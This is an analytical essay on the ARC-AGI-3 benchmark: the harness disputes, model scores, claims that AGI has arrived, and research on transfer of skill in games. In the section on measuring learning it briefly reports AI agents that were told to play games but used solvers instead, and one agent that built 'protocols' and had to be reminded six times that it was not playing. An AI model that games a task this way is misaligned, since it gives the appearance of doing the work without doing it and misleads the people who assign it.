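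The next Claude model, Opus 4.8, got further before failing. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 1.5% and completed the first three levels of DC22. On level 4 it spent about 490 actions going through five theories that contradicted one another. It made no progress on TR87, though most models make some. An older Claude using the Duke harness had scored nearly perfectly on a variant of TR87, so the newer model had not yet made the harness unnecessary.

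### Why ARC Prize bars task-specific harnesses

ARC Prize leaves harnesses like Duke's out of its official results because it wants to measure the intelligence of the AI system, not that of the people who prepared it for the test. It worries that developers may build a system with knowledge of particular public games, or prepare it for ARC-AGI-3 in general, for instance by training it on thousands of imitation games. To demonstrate the first problem, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions but, like Chollet's lookup table, would be useless in a new game.

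Official tests therefore use the hidden games, with the same prompt for every model and no added tools. ARC Prize compares this to a person walking into its testing centre without having heard of the games. According to The Decoder, Chollet argues that if ordinary people can manage without special instructions, a truly general system should too. He thinks anyone who believes such a system is possible should expect one to solve ARC-AGI-3 eventually, and that the alternative is to see AI as an automation tool that will always need human help with new tasks.

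A position between these two is that a system might need no advice about any game but still need a good memory and a way to run programs. The people in the testing centre had their own memories, while the models carried forward only what they wrote in their replies. A notebook could help a model remember without telling it how to play TR87.

Some results suggest that general tools help a lot. The company Symbolica (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games using Symbolica's harness. In this harness, one copy of the model directs others, which send it short summaries. Symbolica compares this score with the 0.25% that Opus scored alone, but that figure comes from the harder hidden games, so the real gain is probably smaller.

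The competition provides better evidence because it uses hidden games. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize to Tufa Labs for a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python, much as the model in the Duke harness does. The prize shows that this approach could beat rival entries on games its makers had not seen, but not that it came close to human performance.

Tools alone don't guarantee a high score, however. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a harness with memory and the ability to run code, and it scored only 5.2% on the public games. Continual Harness, whose creators include Seth Karten and Joel Zhang from the Pokémon projects, rewrites its own instructions, memory and helpers as it plays, and it scored 20.5%. These entries may have used different models, so the scores don't show how much each harness contributed.

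ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to become part of the models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In ARC Prize's account, this began as an outside addition to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

The official test excludes a tool that an outside researcher adds, but allows the same tool if the provider runs it behind its own interface, where ARC Prize can't see it. One can argue that a provider's built-in tools are more likely to be general because its system has to serve customers with all sorts of tasks, but only if the provider has not prepared the system for the test. ARC Prize says it can discount such preparation only as far as possible. The rule became a practical dispute in July 2026, when OpenAI reported that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between turns and condensing its long history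 had tripled the model's score.

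## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: one model, two test setups

In early July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a clear case of failure to transfer. According to OpenAI, it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. But it scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's semi-private games. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary published that month in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, calls the score scandalous for a model so good at mathematics and programming.

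The model had almost certainly read about FireRed, which doesn't penalize slow play. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, hides its rules and penalizes extra actions so heavily that a player who finished every level using about 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline would score only 7.8%. But wasted moves were not GPT-5.6 Sol's only problem. When OpenAI's researchers looked at some of its attempts, they saw it think for a long time about each action and make little progress.

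Training data about a game can't explain everything the model did well, either. Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, showed it winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. This is better evidence of learning than FireRed is, but it is only one successful run, and much of the training data about the first Slay the Spire probably applied to the sequel.

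### Claude Opus 5 reaches 30.2%

On 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, nearly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's score and twenty times Opus 4.8's. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize had little time for testing and ran the model only at the "high" reasoning setting, so a longer test at the maximum setting might have given a different score.

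A jump that large could mean that the model had become better at learning games, or that Anthropic had trained it on games of this kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence for the second possibility. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

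Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, but we can't tell from Witness what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, since a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. Both points seem fair. A drop on one unusual game is weak evidence, but it is a result one would expect if the model had learned the genre better than it had learned how to learn.

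### OpenAI's two settings

Five days later, OpenAI argued that the official test had failed to show much of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. On each turn, the model receives a request with the prompt and the current screen, writes private reasoning, and then replies with an action. It keeps no memory between requests, so each new request has to include any information from earlier turns that the model needs.

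According to OpenAI, the official harness lost information in two ways:

- After each action it discarded the private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the thinking that had led to them.
- Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see about forty screens at most.

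Suppose a player discovers on its fourth action that one key turns a container. By the sixtieth action, it no longer has the screens that showed this. Unless it wrote the discovery down and kept repeating the note, it has to discover the key's effect again.

OpenAI rebuilt the harness with two settings from its own programming interface. The first, *retained reasoning*, includes the model's earlier private reasoning in each new request. The second, *compaction*, summarizes a conversation that has grown too long, so the model keeps the main points but loses detail. OpenAI trains its models to work with both settings and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

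On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings, while producing about a sixth as much text. It spent less time on each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for the two settings, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

OpenAI's opening example was CD82, a game about pouring paint to copy a pattern. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first of its six levels, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new settings. In May, ARC Prize had used Opus 4.7's attempts at the same game to illustrate how a model can notice what each key does without understanding how the keys work together. OpenAI's result suggests another possible cause for such failures, because connecting two discoveries is hard for a model that has lost the reasoning behind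 the first. It doesn't overturn ARC Prize's analysis, since the two tests used different models.

OpenAI also used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If that estimate is right, the settings brought the model's score much closer to the average tester's, but it was still lower. The official harness therefore accounts for a large part of the apparent failure, but not all of it.

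#### Public games and semi-private ones

The 38.3% comes from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones used for official scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts it beside Opus 5's 30.2% as if OpenAI's model had taken the lead, but the two models played different games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. If the settings had raised both scores by the same factor, it would have reached about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. That is a rough guess, because the gain may not be proportional.

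The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded fairly favorably. Chollet still objected to harnesses built for the benchmark, but he accepted general settings that were available to all of a provider's customers and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He said ARC Prize had already discussed with OpenAI at length how to test its models, especially with compaction. He conceded that letting each provider use its own settings creates a "potential parity issue", but he thought this acceptable if the settings and cost were clearly reported.

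ARC Prize had already changed its own setup once. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, it reworded the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward with each action. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. So official scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable either.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

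When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both of its harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only its own notes. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter does the same job as OpenAI's two settings.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

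| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

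Effort made almost no difference with the adapter but mattered a lot with the Standard harness. With that harness, runs with more thinking mostly cost less, presumably because a player that doesn't understand the game makes many more moves. The adapter was also cheaper at every level.

The bottom row is the most informative. With effort set to none, Astra should have produced little or no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, yet it scored 61.5 points higher with the adapter than with the Standard harness. If the setting works as its name suggests, most of that gain must have come from keeping and condensing the rest of the conversation, which included the screens, the moves and the model's own replies. Retained reasoning may therefore matter less, and a usable record of events more, than OpenAI's July account suggests.

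Oddly, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none in the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. One guess is that a model without private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, where it can keep them as notes, while a model that reasons briefly in private may lose that work after every move. This would fit OpenAI's complaint about the harness.

#### What the press compared

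The most widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. It also notes that TNW's launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

TNW's correction introduces a smaller error by calling the adapter "OpenAI's". It uses context-management features that OpenAI designed, but it is one of ARC Prize's two setups, and ARC Prize plans to report results from both. The headline also credits the harness with too much:

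| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra did better on the harder games without the extra memory than GPT-5.6 Sol did on the easier games with it, so the model must have improved considerably, regardless of the harness. The missing score would show how much of the increase from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the model and how much from the harness.

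### How Astra played

With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On a level with a baseline of 40 actions, a reduction of that size would mean using about 19. By this measure, Astra learned from less experience than the typical successful player.

ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, its staff had expected that even a model that could finish the games would need many more moves than a person to explore them.

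This efficiency refers only to moves. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, whereas Astra's best run cost around $340 per game. The score includes neither amount, and Chollet's measure of intelligence doesn't count computing power either.

#### Notes in a private shorthand

Astra also wrote unusually good notes. It described each game in a compact notation that it made up as it played. ARC Prize gives these examples, the first three from a game called S5I5 and the last from WA30:

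| Astra's note | What it records |
|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | The level, how far a part has turned, and the lengths of the moving parts |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A plan: three changes, in order, to the parts in colours 8 and 10 |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | The position on the screen of the control for each operation |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The turn, the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and which way it faces |

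The third note replaces thousands of cells with three facts about the controls, and those facts stay true as the picture changes. A player that keeps such notes needs the old screens less. This may partly explain why Astra did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the Standard harness, although ARC Prize has not tested how well Astra plays without its shorthand.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run programs. In TU93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle the rules of combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. In the first Gemini run of Pokémon, Joel Zhang added a route-finding helper after he noticed that the model was getting lost. Astra, by contrast, identified what it needed and built it during the game, so a developer deserves much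 less of the credit.

The PRO-LONG results show what the model can do together with its tools. ARC Prize warns against comparing them directly with the results of people, who had neither a scratch pad nor a way to run code.

### The position in December 2026

As of 22 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at or near the maximum score, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't separate scores by harness. Astra's 99.95% therefore appears in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78%, and readers could easily repeat the comparison that TNW had to correct.

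ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Paktechstan's *ARC Prize 2026*, a news site's account of the announcement, gives scores with both harnesses for two models and a Standard score for a third. The scores it attributes to the adapter match ARC Prize's own page, but the Standard ones rest on Paktechstan's account alone:

| Model | ARC Prize's results page | Standard harness, according to Paktechstan |
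|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 49.8% |

If these figures are right, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon score almost the same with the adapter but differ by more than 30 points on the Standard harness, so the Standard harness measures something that the adapter hides. The most likely explanation is that the Claude model is better at deciding what to write down, or at playing from its notes.

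Smaller models still show the older pattern of success on one test and failure on the next. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which use static puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. Given GPT-5.6 Sol's results, it would be rash to treat such scores as the models' limits until someone tests the models with their history preserved.

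#### The offline competition

Systems entered in the competition must run without an internet connection, so they can't use GPT-6.2 or Claude. They play the fully private games, which none of the developers has seen. According to Paktechstan, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. According to a press release from the runner-up's organisation, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, there were 4,923 teams, and first and second place were 1.40 percentage points apart.

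ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers a grand prize of $700,000 to the first eligible entry to score 100%. Paktechstan reports that nobody has claimed it. GPT-6.2 got a perfect score but doesn't qualify, because it isn't an offline entry and it played the semi-private games.

If the winning system resembles the small code-writing model that earned Tufa Labs the milestone prize, then a good harness can greatly improve a weak model's performance, even on games the harness's developers have never seen. But the developers knew they were building for ARC-AGI-3 and could prepare for its grids, its controls and its way of hiding the rules. Their score is therefore evidence of generalisation within that format, but only weak evidence of generalisation to other kinds of game.

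### A patch, or the removal of a handicap

Like many patches, OpenAI's change began with a model doing badly on a well-known test. Its developers studied the failures and changed the setup until the score rose, working with the public games, which anyone can inspect. Someone who distrusts developers' repairs has reason to be suspicious of that history.

But customers were already using both settings for other work, so the settings were not a fix made for ARC-AGI-3. Neither contains any information about a game. ARC Prize then ran Astra on semi-private games with the same kind of support, and the model's score rose by 37 points. If OpenAI had picked settings that happened to suit the 25 public games, the gain should have been smaller on the semi-private ones.

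Compaction gives the model no answer that it hasn't already worked out or observed, and keeping a record of what the player has seen and thought is just as useful in a new game. Other kinds of help contain knowledge of one particular game. Zhang's hint about the Lift Key supplied a fact that Gemini had failed to discover, and ARC Prize's demonstration harness replays complete human solutions. Neither would help with a new game.

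The human comparison also favours OpenAI. The people in ARC Prize's testing centre remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. Under the equivalent of the July harness, they would have forgotten it after every move and continued from a few scribbled lines and a limited set of recent pictures. Most of them would probably have played worse. ARC Prize declines to compare PRO-LONG results with people's because people had no code interpreter. By the same standard, it should be cautious about comparing people's results with those of a model that loses its reasoning after every move.

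ARC Prize reasonably answers that managing one's own memory is part of being intelligent. It says the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to preserve. It believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The Pokémon runs give this view some support, since Claude lost a lot of time by deleting notes it still needed. A system that can't tell which of its discoveries will matter later has a weakness that a provider's software can hide.

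The Standard harness also allows comparisons between companies. With the adapter, each provider uses its own method of condensing a conversation, and ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that method preserves. A provider could in principle train its summariser on imitation puzzle games. But it could also train the model itself on them, which would raise the Standard score too. So hidden preparation is a reason to doubt any high score on ARC-AGI-3, including the 62.7%, not just scores obtained with the adapter.

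On balance, "removal of a handicap" is the better description of the adapter for judging whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, because the adapter lets a model use what it has learned without giving it any information about what to learn. The Standard harness tests how well a model manages with little more than its own notes, so a low score there should be treated as evidence of poor memory management more than of an inability to work out rules.

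GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was therefore a poor measure of what the model could learn. It still reached only 38.3% on the easier games after the handicap was removed, so the handicap didn't cause all of its failure. The rest can't have been due to a fixed limit of language models, because another model from the same company came close to a perfect score two months later.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

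Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed after these results that the AGI era had begun. Much of the best argument for his claim comes from ARC Prize's own statements. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and it built the benchmark to measure how far AI still falls short of that. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, Kamradt says that Astra effectively reached human-level performance on ARC-AGI-3 and marks a significant advance in how efficiently a model can learn to handle new environments.

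To be consistent, people who took the low scores of March 2026 as evidence that models lacked general intelligence should also take the high scores of September as evidence for it.

ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but still says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not invent this reservation after a machine had won. Each game has a narrow format and a definite goal, and always responds in exactly the same way to the same actions, unlike most real tasks.

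ARC Prize's definition requires that a system be able to acquire "any" skill people can. Failing at games that most people can learn is therefore enough to show that a system doesn't meet the definition, while success shows only that it can acquire that sort of skill. So readers can greatly revise their view of Astra's ability to learn small puzzle games without accepting Brockman's conclusion. According to Paktechstan, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones.

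Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, disputed that Astra was AGI in "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra". He also has open public bets, including one made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. They include writing screenplays good enough to win an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are not direct evidence about either task.

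Another of the ten tasks is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's results are relevant to this task. The two men fixed its wording almost two years before Astra's release, so neither can adjust it to suit the outcome. To win on this task, Brundage would need similar results from games with moving pictures, time pressure and worlds much larger than a 64-by-64 grid.

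## How people and AI agents take to games they have never played

Psychologists have looked for transfer of skill in people for more than a century and have mostly found less of it than they expected. This matters when a machine masters one game and fails at the next, because it is natural to assume that a person would have carried the skill across. Some of the best evidence about people comes from chess.

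### Chess masters away from the board

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that a master remembers familiar groups of pieces, so the skill disappears without such groups to recognise. Later studies found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, though it is much smaller than their advantage on real positions.

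Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's 2016 review, *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?*, combined 24 studies of more than 5,000 young people. Those who had chess lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on tests of other skills, which would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 63% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading.

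Those figures are probably too high. In most of the studies, the comparison group just had ordinary lessons, and children who get a new activity and an enthusiastic instructor may try harder for a while whatever the activity is. An active control group, which also gets a new activity, deals with this problem. Sala and Gobet later ran an experiment with 233 pupils, in which one group learned chess for 25 hours, another played draughts and a third did neither. The groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving. Another of their reviews, *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), found that the benefits of chess, music and memory training were smaller in better-designed studies.

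This evidence offers a fair but limited defense of a Go network that can't play chess. If 25 hours of chess don't measurably improve a child's arithmetic, it seems odd to demand that a program's Go skill help it with anything else. But arithmetic is much less similar to chess than Go is, and these reviews did not test whether chess players learn other board games faster.

The usual reply is that a chess master playing Go for the first time is a beginner but understands the rules within minutes and plays sensibly within hours. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* suggests that if Magnus Carlsen gave up chess, he could be a decent contender in the Pentamind, a championship for all-round games players. In the other games, he would rely mostly on his ability to learn.

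I think this reply succeeds, but it gives chess very little of the credit.

A clever person who had never played chess would also learn Go in an afternoon, so the ability to learn must not come from playing chess. People start badly at new games too, so it is fair to judge a machine by how quickly it improves at the second game.

### What a beginner already knows

People also start a new game with a great deal of knowledge. Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They changed how a simple platform game with ladders, hazards and a goal looked, without changing how it worked. In some versions, plain blocks of colour replaced the recognisable pictures. In others, players could no longer tell objects from background, or objects of the same kind no longer looked alike.

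People finished the original game in about two minutes, but took more than 20 to finish a version in which they couldn't use most of what they knew about objects. General knowledge was especially important, such as knowing that objects matter and that things that look the same behave the same. Most of the changes had much less effect on a reinforcement learning agent, which started without any of this knowledge.

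The agent was extremely slow on every version. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that an agent of this kind needs four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually need ten hours or less to work out the mechanics of a new one. This comparison understates the gap, because the 37 hours were for a simple game like Dubey's, which people finish in minutes.

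Comparing a person with an untrained agent on a new game mixes up how well each one learns with how much each one knew at the start. One remedy is to remove familiar cues, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 did. But their games still draw on basic knowledge about objects, and Dubey's results suggest that this is the more valuable part of what people know. People therefore kept a large head start on ARC-AGI-3, and some of the models' early failures may have come from lacking that knowledge.

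Language models complicate the comparison further. They have never pushed a box, but they have been trained on more writing about games than any person could read. A fair test of whether a system can cope with new tasks as it is can let people and AI systems use everything they know. A fair test of how efficiently it learns has to account for what each already knew, as Chollet's formula does by including priors.

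### Measuring the learning

In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe learning a new game as building a world model, an internal picture of what the objects in the game are and what happens when the player acts on them. Some parts of the model apply to only one game, such as knowing what a mushroom does in Super Mario. More abstract parts, such as a rough understanding of gravity, carry over to other games and make the specific parts quicker to learn.

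They express this with Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief in the light of evidence:

P(model | observations) ∝ P(observations | model) × P(model)

Suppose a player who touches a spiky tile loses health 80% of the time if the tile is harmful, and 20% of the time if it isn't, because something else may cause the damage. Each touch followed by a loss of health then multiplies the odds that the tile is harmful by four.

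| Belief before the first touch | Touches needed to be at least 97% sure |
|---|---|
| 90% sure that spikes hurt | 1 |
| No idea | 3 |
| 90% sure that spikes are safe | 5 |

Players with the right expectations about a game learn it fastest, followed by those with no expectations and then those with wrong ones. This would explain why people slowed down so much when Dubey's team removed their cues, and why GPT-5.5 had trouble when it treated an unfamiliar puzzle as Breakout.

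To test this kind of learning, the rules of a game have to be new and partly hidden, and a new layout for a familiar game isn't enough. Average people must also be able to pick it up. Ying and colleagues propose measuring three things besides the final score:

- *Sample efficiency*: how much play the agent needs to reach a given level, such as that of an average person.
- *Exploration*: whether the agent tries things that would tell one theory from another, or wanders about. In a 2021 study that they describe, people went to the informative parts of the screen, while a standard deep learning agent spread its moves everywhere.
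- *The agent's model of the game*: whether it can say what the rules are or predict what comes next. AutumnBench lets an agent explore without a score, then asks it to fill in missing parts of a scene, spot events that break the rules, and plan.

The last of these would have shown that Opus 4.7 won a level of KA59 with a false theory. Scores can also mislead in simpler ways. In June, AI Digest (2026) told a group of AI agents it runs in public to play video games, and many used solvers instead of playing. When told to beat the hardest game they could, one agent wrote an impressive library of gameplay "protocols" and had to be reminded six times that it wasn't playing a game.

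ARC Prize, whose co-founder Chollet is one of the paper's authors, has since put some of this into practice with its action-based score and its analysis of the models' reasoning. Some agents now make their model of the game explicit. Luo and colleagues describe Twin, a 2026 system that writes its theory of a game as a program, replays earlier moves to check whether the program predicts them correctly, and then plans with it. People can read the program to see what the agent got wrong.

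Ying and colleagues admit that an agent might adapt quickly without any such model, by matching patterns from very varied training. They regard this as an open question. They also point out that games don't stay new, so a lasting test needs a steady supply of new ones.

### From general game playing to AI GameStore

The idea of testing programs on unfamiliar games is older than deep learning. In general game playing, a program receives a game's rules in a formal language and has to play immediately. Plaat traces the automatic generation of such games to Barney Pell's work in 1992, and considers these programs more general than AlphaZero in one respect, because they work out their own inputs and outputs from the rules, whereas people have to design AlphaZero's for each game.

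*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposed a large, weighted collection of games as a practical version of Legg and Hutter's measure. Togelius argued in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) that general video game playing was the ideal test of general intelligence. The "Gardner test", proposed in Scientific American, would reveal the rules in plain English only when play begins and fail any system that broke one. This would test whether a system can follow instructions and plan, but wouldn't require it to discover anything. By contrast, *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) calls for agents that can cope when the rules change without warning during play.

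In *AI GAMESTORE*, the largest recent attempt, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) want to test machines on all the games that people might invent and enjoy. Some of them also worked on the 2025 proposal. Legg and Hutter's sum, by contrast, gives most of its weight to environments that nobody would want to play in.

They made their first 100 games as follows:

1. They collected about 7,500 entries from the App Store's charts in 15 countries, and the top 500 independent games on Steam, an online shop for computer games.
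2. They kept popular, highly rated games, and had a language model judge which ones would work as short, scored browser games that need no specialist knowledge.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description, and a language model tested and repaired the code.
4. One of the researchers played each game and asked for changes, usually four or five times. A game took about half an hour in all.

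The researchers recruited 106 people online, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. Because the models are slow, the game paused after every second of play while the model chose which keys to press in the next second. The model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and its own notes.

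The best model scored about 8% of the human median and the worst about 5%. The differences between the top six were not statistically significant. Many models needed 20 minutes or more to do what people did in two minutes.

The 8% is a geometric mean, which near-zero results pull down sharply. The researchers set the median human score in each game to 100 and raised any score below 1 to 1 before averaging. A model that scored 25 in 60 games and 1 in the other 40 would have an ordinary average of 15.4 but a geometric mean of only 6.9. The actual results were roughly like this. The models got almost nothing from 30 to 40 of the games, mostly reached 10 to 30% of the human level in those where they made progress, and beat the median person in a handful of easy ones.

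Ying and colleagues also rated how much each game demands of seven abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The models did worst on games that need memory, planning and working out hidden rules. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main explanation, since the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. However, the finding about memory is based on very few games. The average demand for memory was only 0.2, so at most 20 of the 100 games could have needed any, and at most six could have reached the middle of the scale.

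The setup also resembles the one OpenAI objected to in July 2026, because the models had to rely on their notes and a few recent screens. Newer models also do much better on ARC-AGI-3, which mainly tests memory and the ability to work out hidden rules. The AI GameStore results describe the models of 2025 well, but newer models may not have the same weaknesses.

### Togelius's argument and the hundred most popular games

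Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and several colleagues concluded more broadly in a 2026 paper that AI could not yet play an arbitrary new game. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case against each of the main methods. Reinforcement learning takes millions of games and produces agents that fail when colours or positions change. Planning programs adapt better, but they need a fast, accurate simulation of the game, which most video games don't offer. Language models have learned from text rather than from sequences of game states and actions, and their successes depend on harnesses made for particular games.

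In an interview for NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius described updating an older collection of test games and trying language models on it. He said of the models, "They absolutely suck. All of them." According to the paper, as quoted in Popular Science, if a language model meets a game it hasn't seen before, "the result is almost certain failure".

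Within the year, that was no longer true in general. GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3's unseen games even with the Standard harness. The objection to planning has also weakened, at least for small games, because some agents can write their own simulation of a game that doesn't come with one. Twin does this as it plays, and Astra did something similar when it could run code.

The argument is stronger for games that keep running while the player thinks. On four public game benchmarks that Luo and colleagues report, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points when the game paused for it to think, and 17.6 when the game kept running. A far smaller model, trained on recorded play, fell only from about 34 to 29.5, so it scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when the game kept running. In another test, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a faster model in five of six types of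 game when the games paused. When they kept running, it averaged 1.5 out of 100 and the faster model averaged 13.5.

Results from long games are still hard to judge. In 2026, four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon took about 27 hours to defeat the Ender Dragon, the usual final goal of Minecraft, and wrote 2,783 small programs along the way. A person might take that long. But this was a single run on the Easy setting, a software library handled the controls, and people have written a great deal about Minecraft.

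Togelius and colleagues propose a much harder standard. A system should be able to play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without having trained on them, after about as much playing time as a person would need. NYU Tandon puts that at perhaps tens of hours for a skilled player. None of the results above meets this standard. Popular Science mentions Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 as a sign of progress because it can act in some 3D games that it didn't train on, but following instructions in a new world is much less demanding than winning a hundred different games.

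One advantage of this standard is that nobody can choose the games to make a machine look good or bad. But popular games have guides, videos and forums, so it would be nearly impossible to show that a language model had learned nothing about them beforehand. Games released after the model's training would be better. Some popular games also have no clear way to win, and others are contests against experienced people. Few people could do well at all 100 games in tens of hours each, so a system that did well at 80 might already match most of us.

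A smaller version would be easier to run. The programmer who blogs as vjeux has offered $10,000 for an AI that can beat the Steam game Gambonanza on its own and without prior knowledge of it. He beat it in about two hours on his first, casual attempt. One game can't show generality, but a series of such prizes, each for a newly released game, would come close to what Togelius is asking for.

It would also help to know which parts of the harness a result depends on. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses six popular games and a harness with separate aids for perception, memory and reasoning, each of which can be switched off. Switching them off would be more informative on games that the models hadn't read about.

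### Minesweeper and Frozen Lake

The tests so far measure whether a system can play a new game, but not whether having learned another game helps. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, claim to have shown that it can help. Their agent, CEL, is a small language model that learns in two ways. After every few games, it reads the record of play and rewrites a rulebook and a set of strategic tips, both in plain English. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the model itself, based only on whether it won.

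The model starts with a list of possible actions and no rules. Before each move, it uses its rulebook to predict the result of every available action, then picks the action with the best predicted result. The games were Minesweeper, on a 5-by-5 grid with three mines, and Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a 6-by-6 grid while avoiding six holes.

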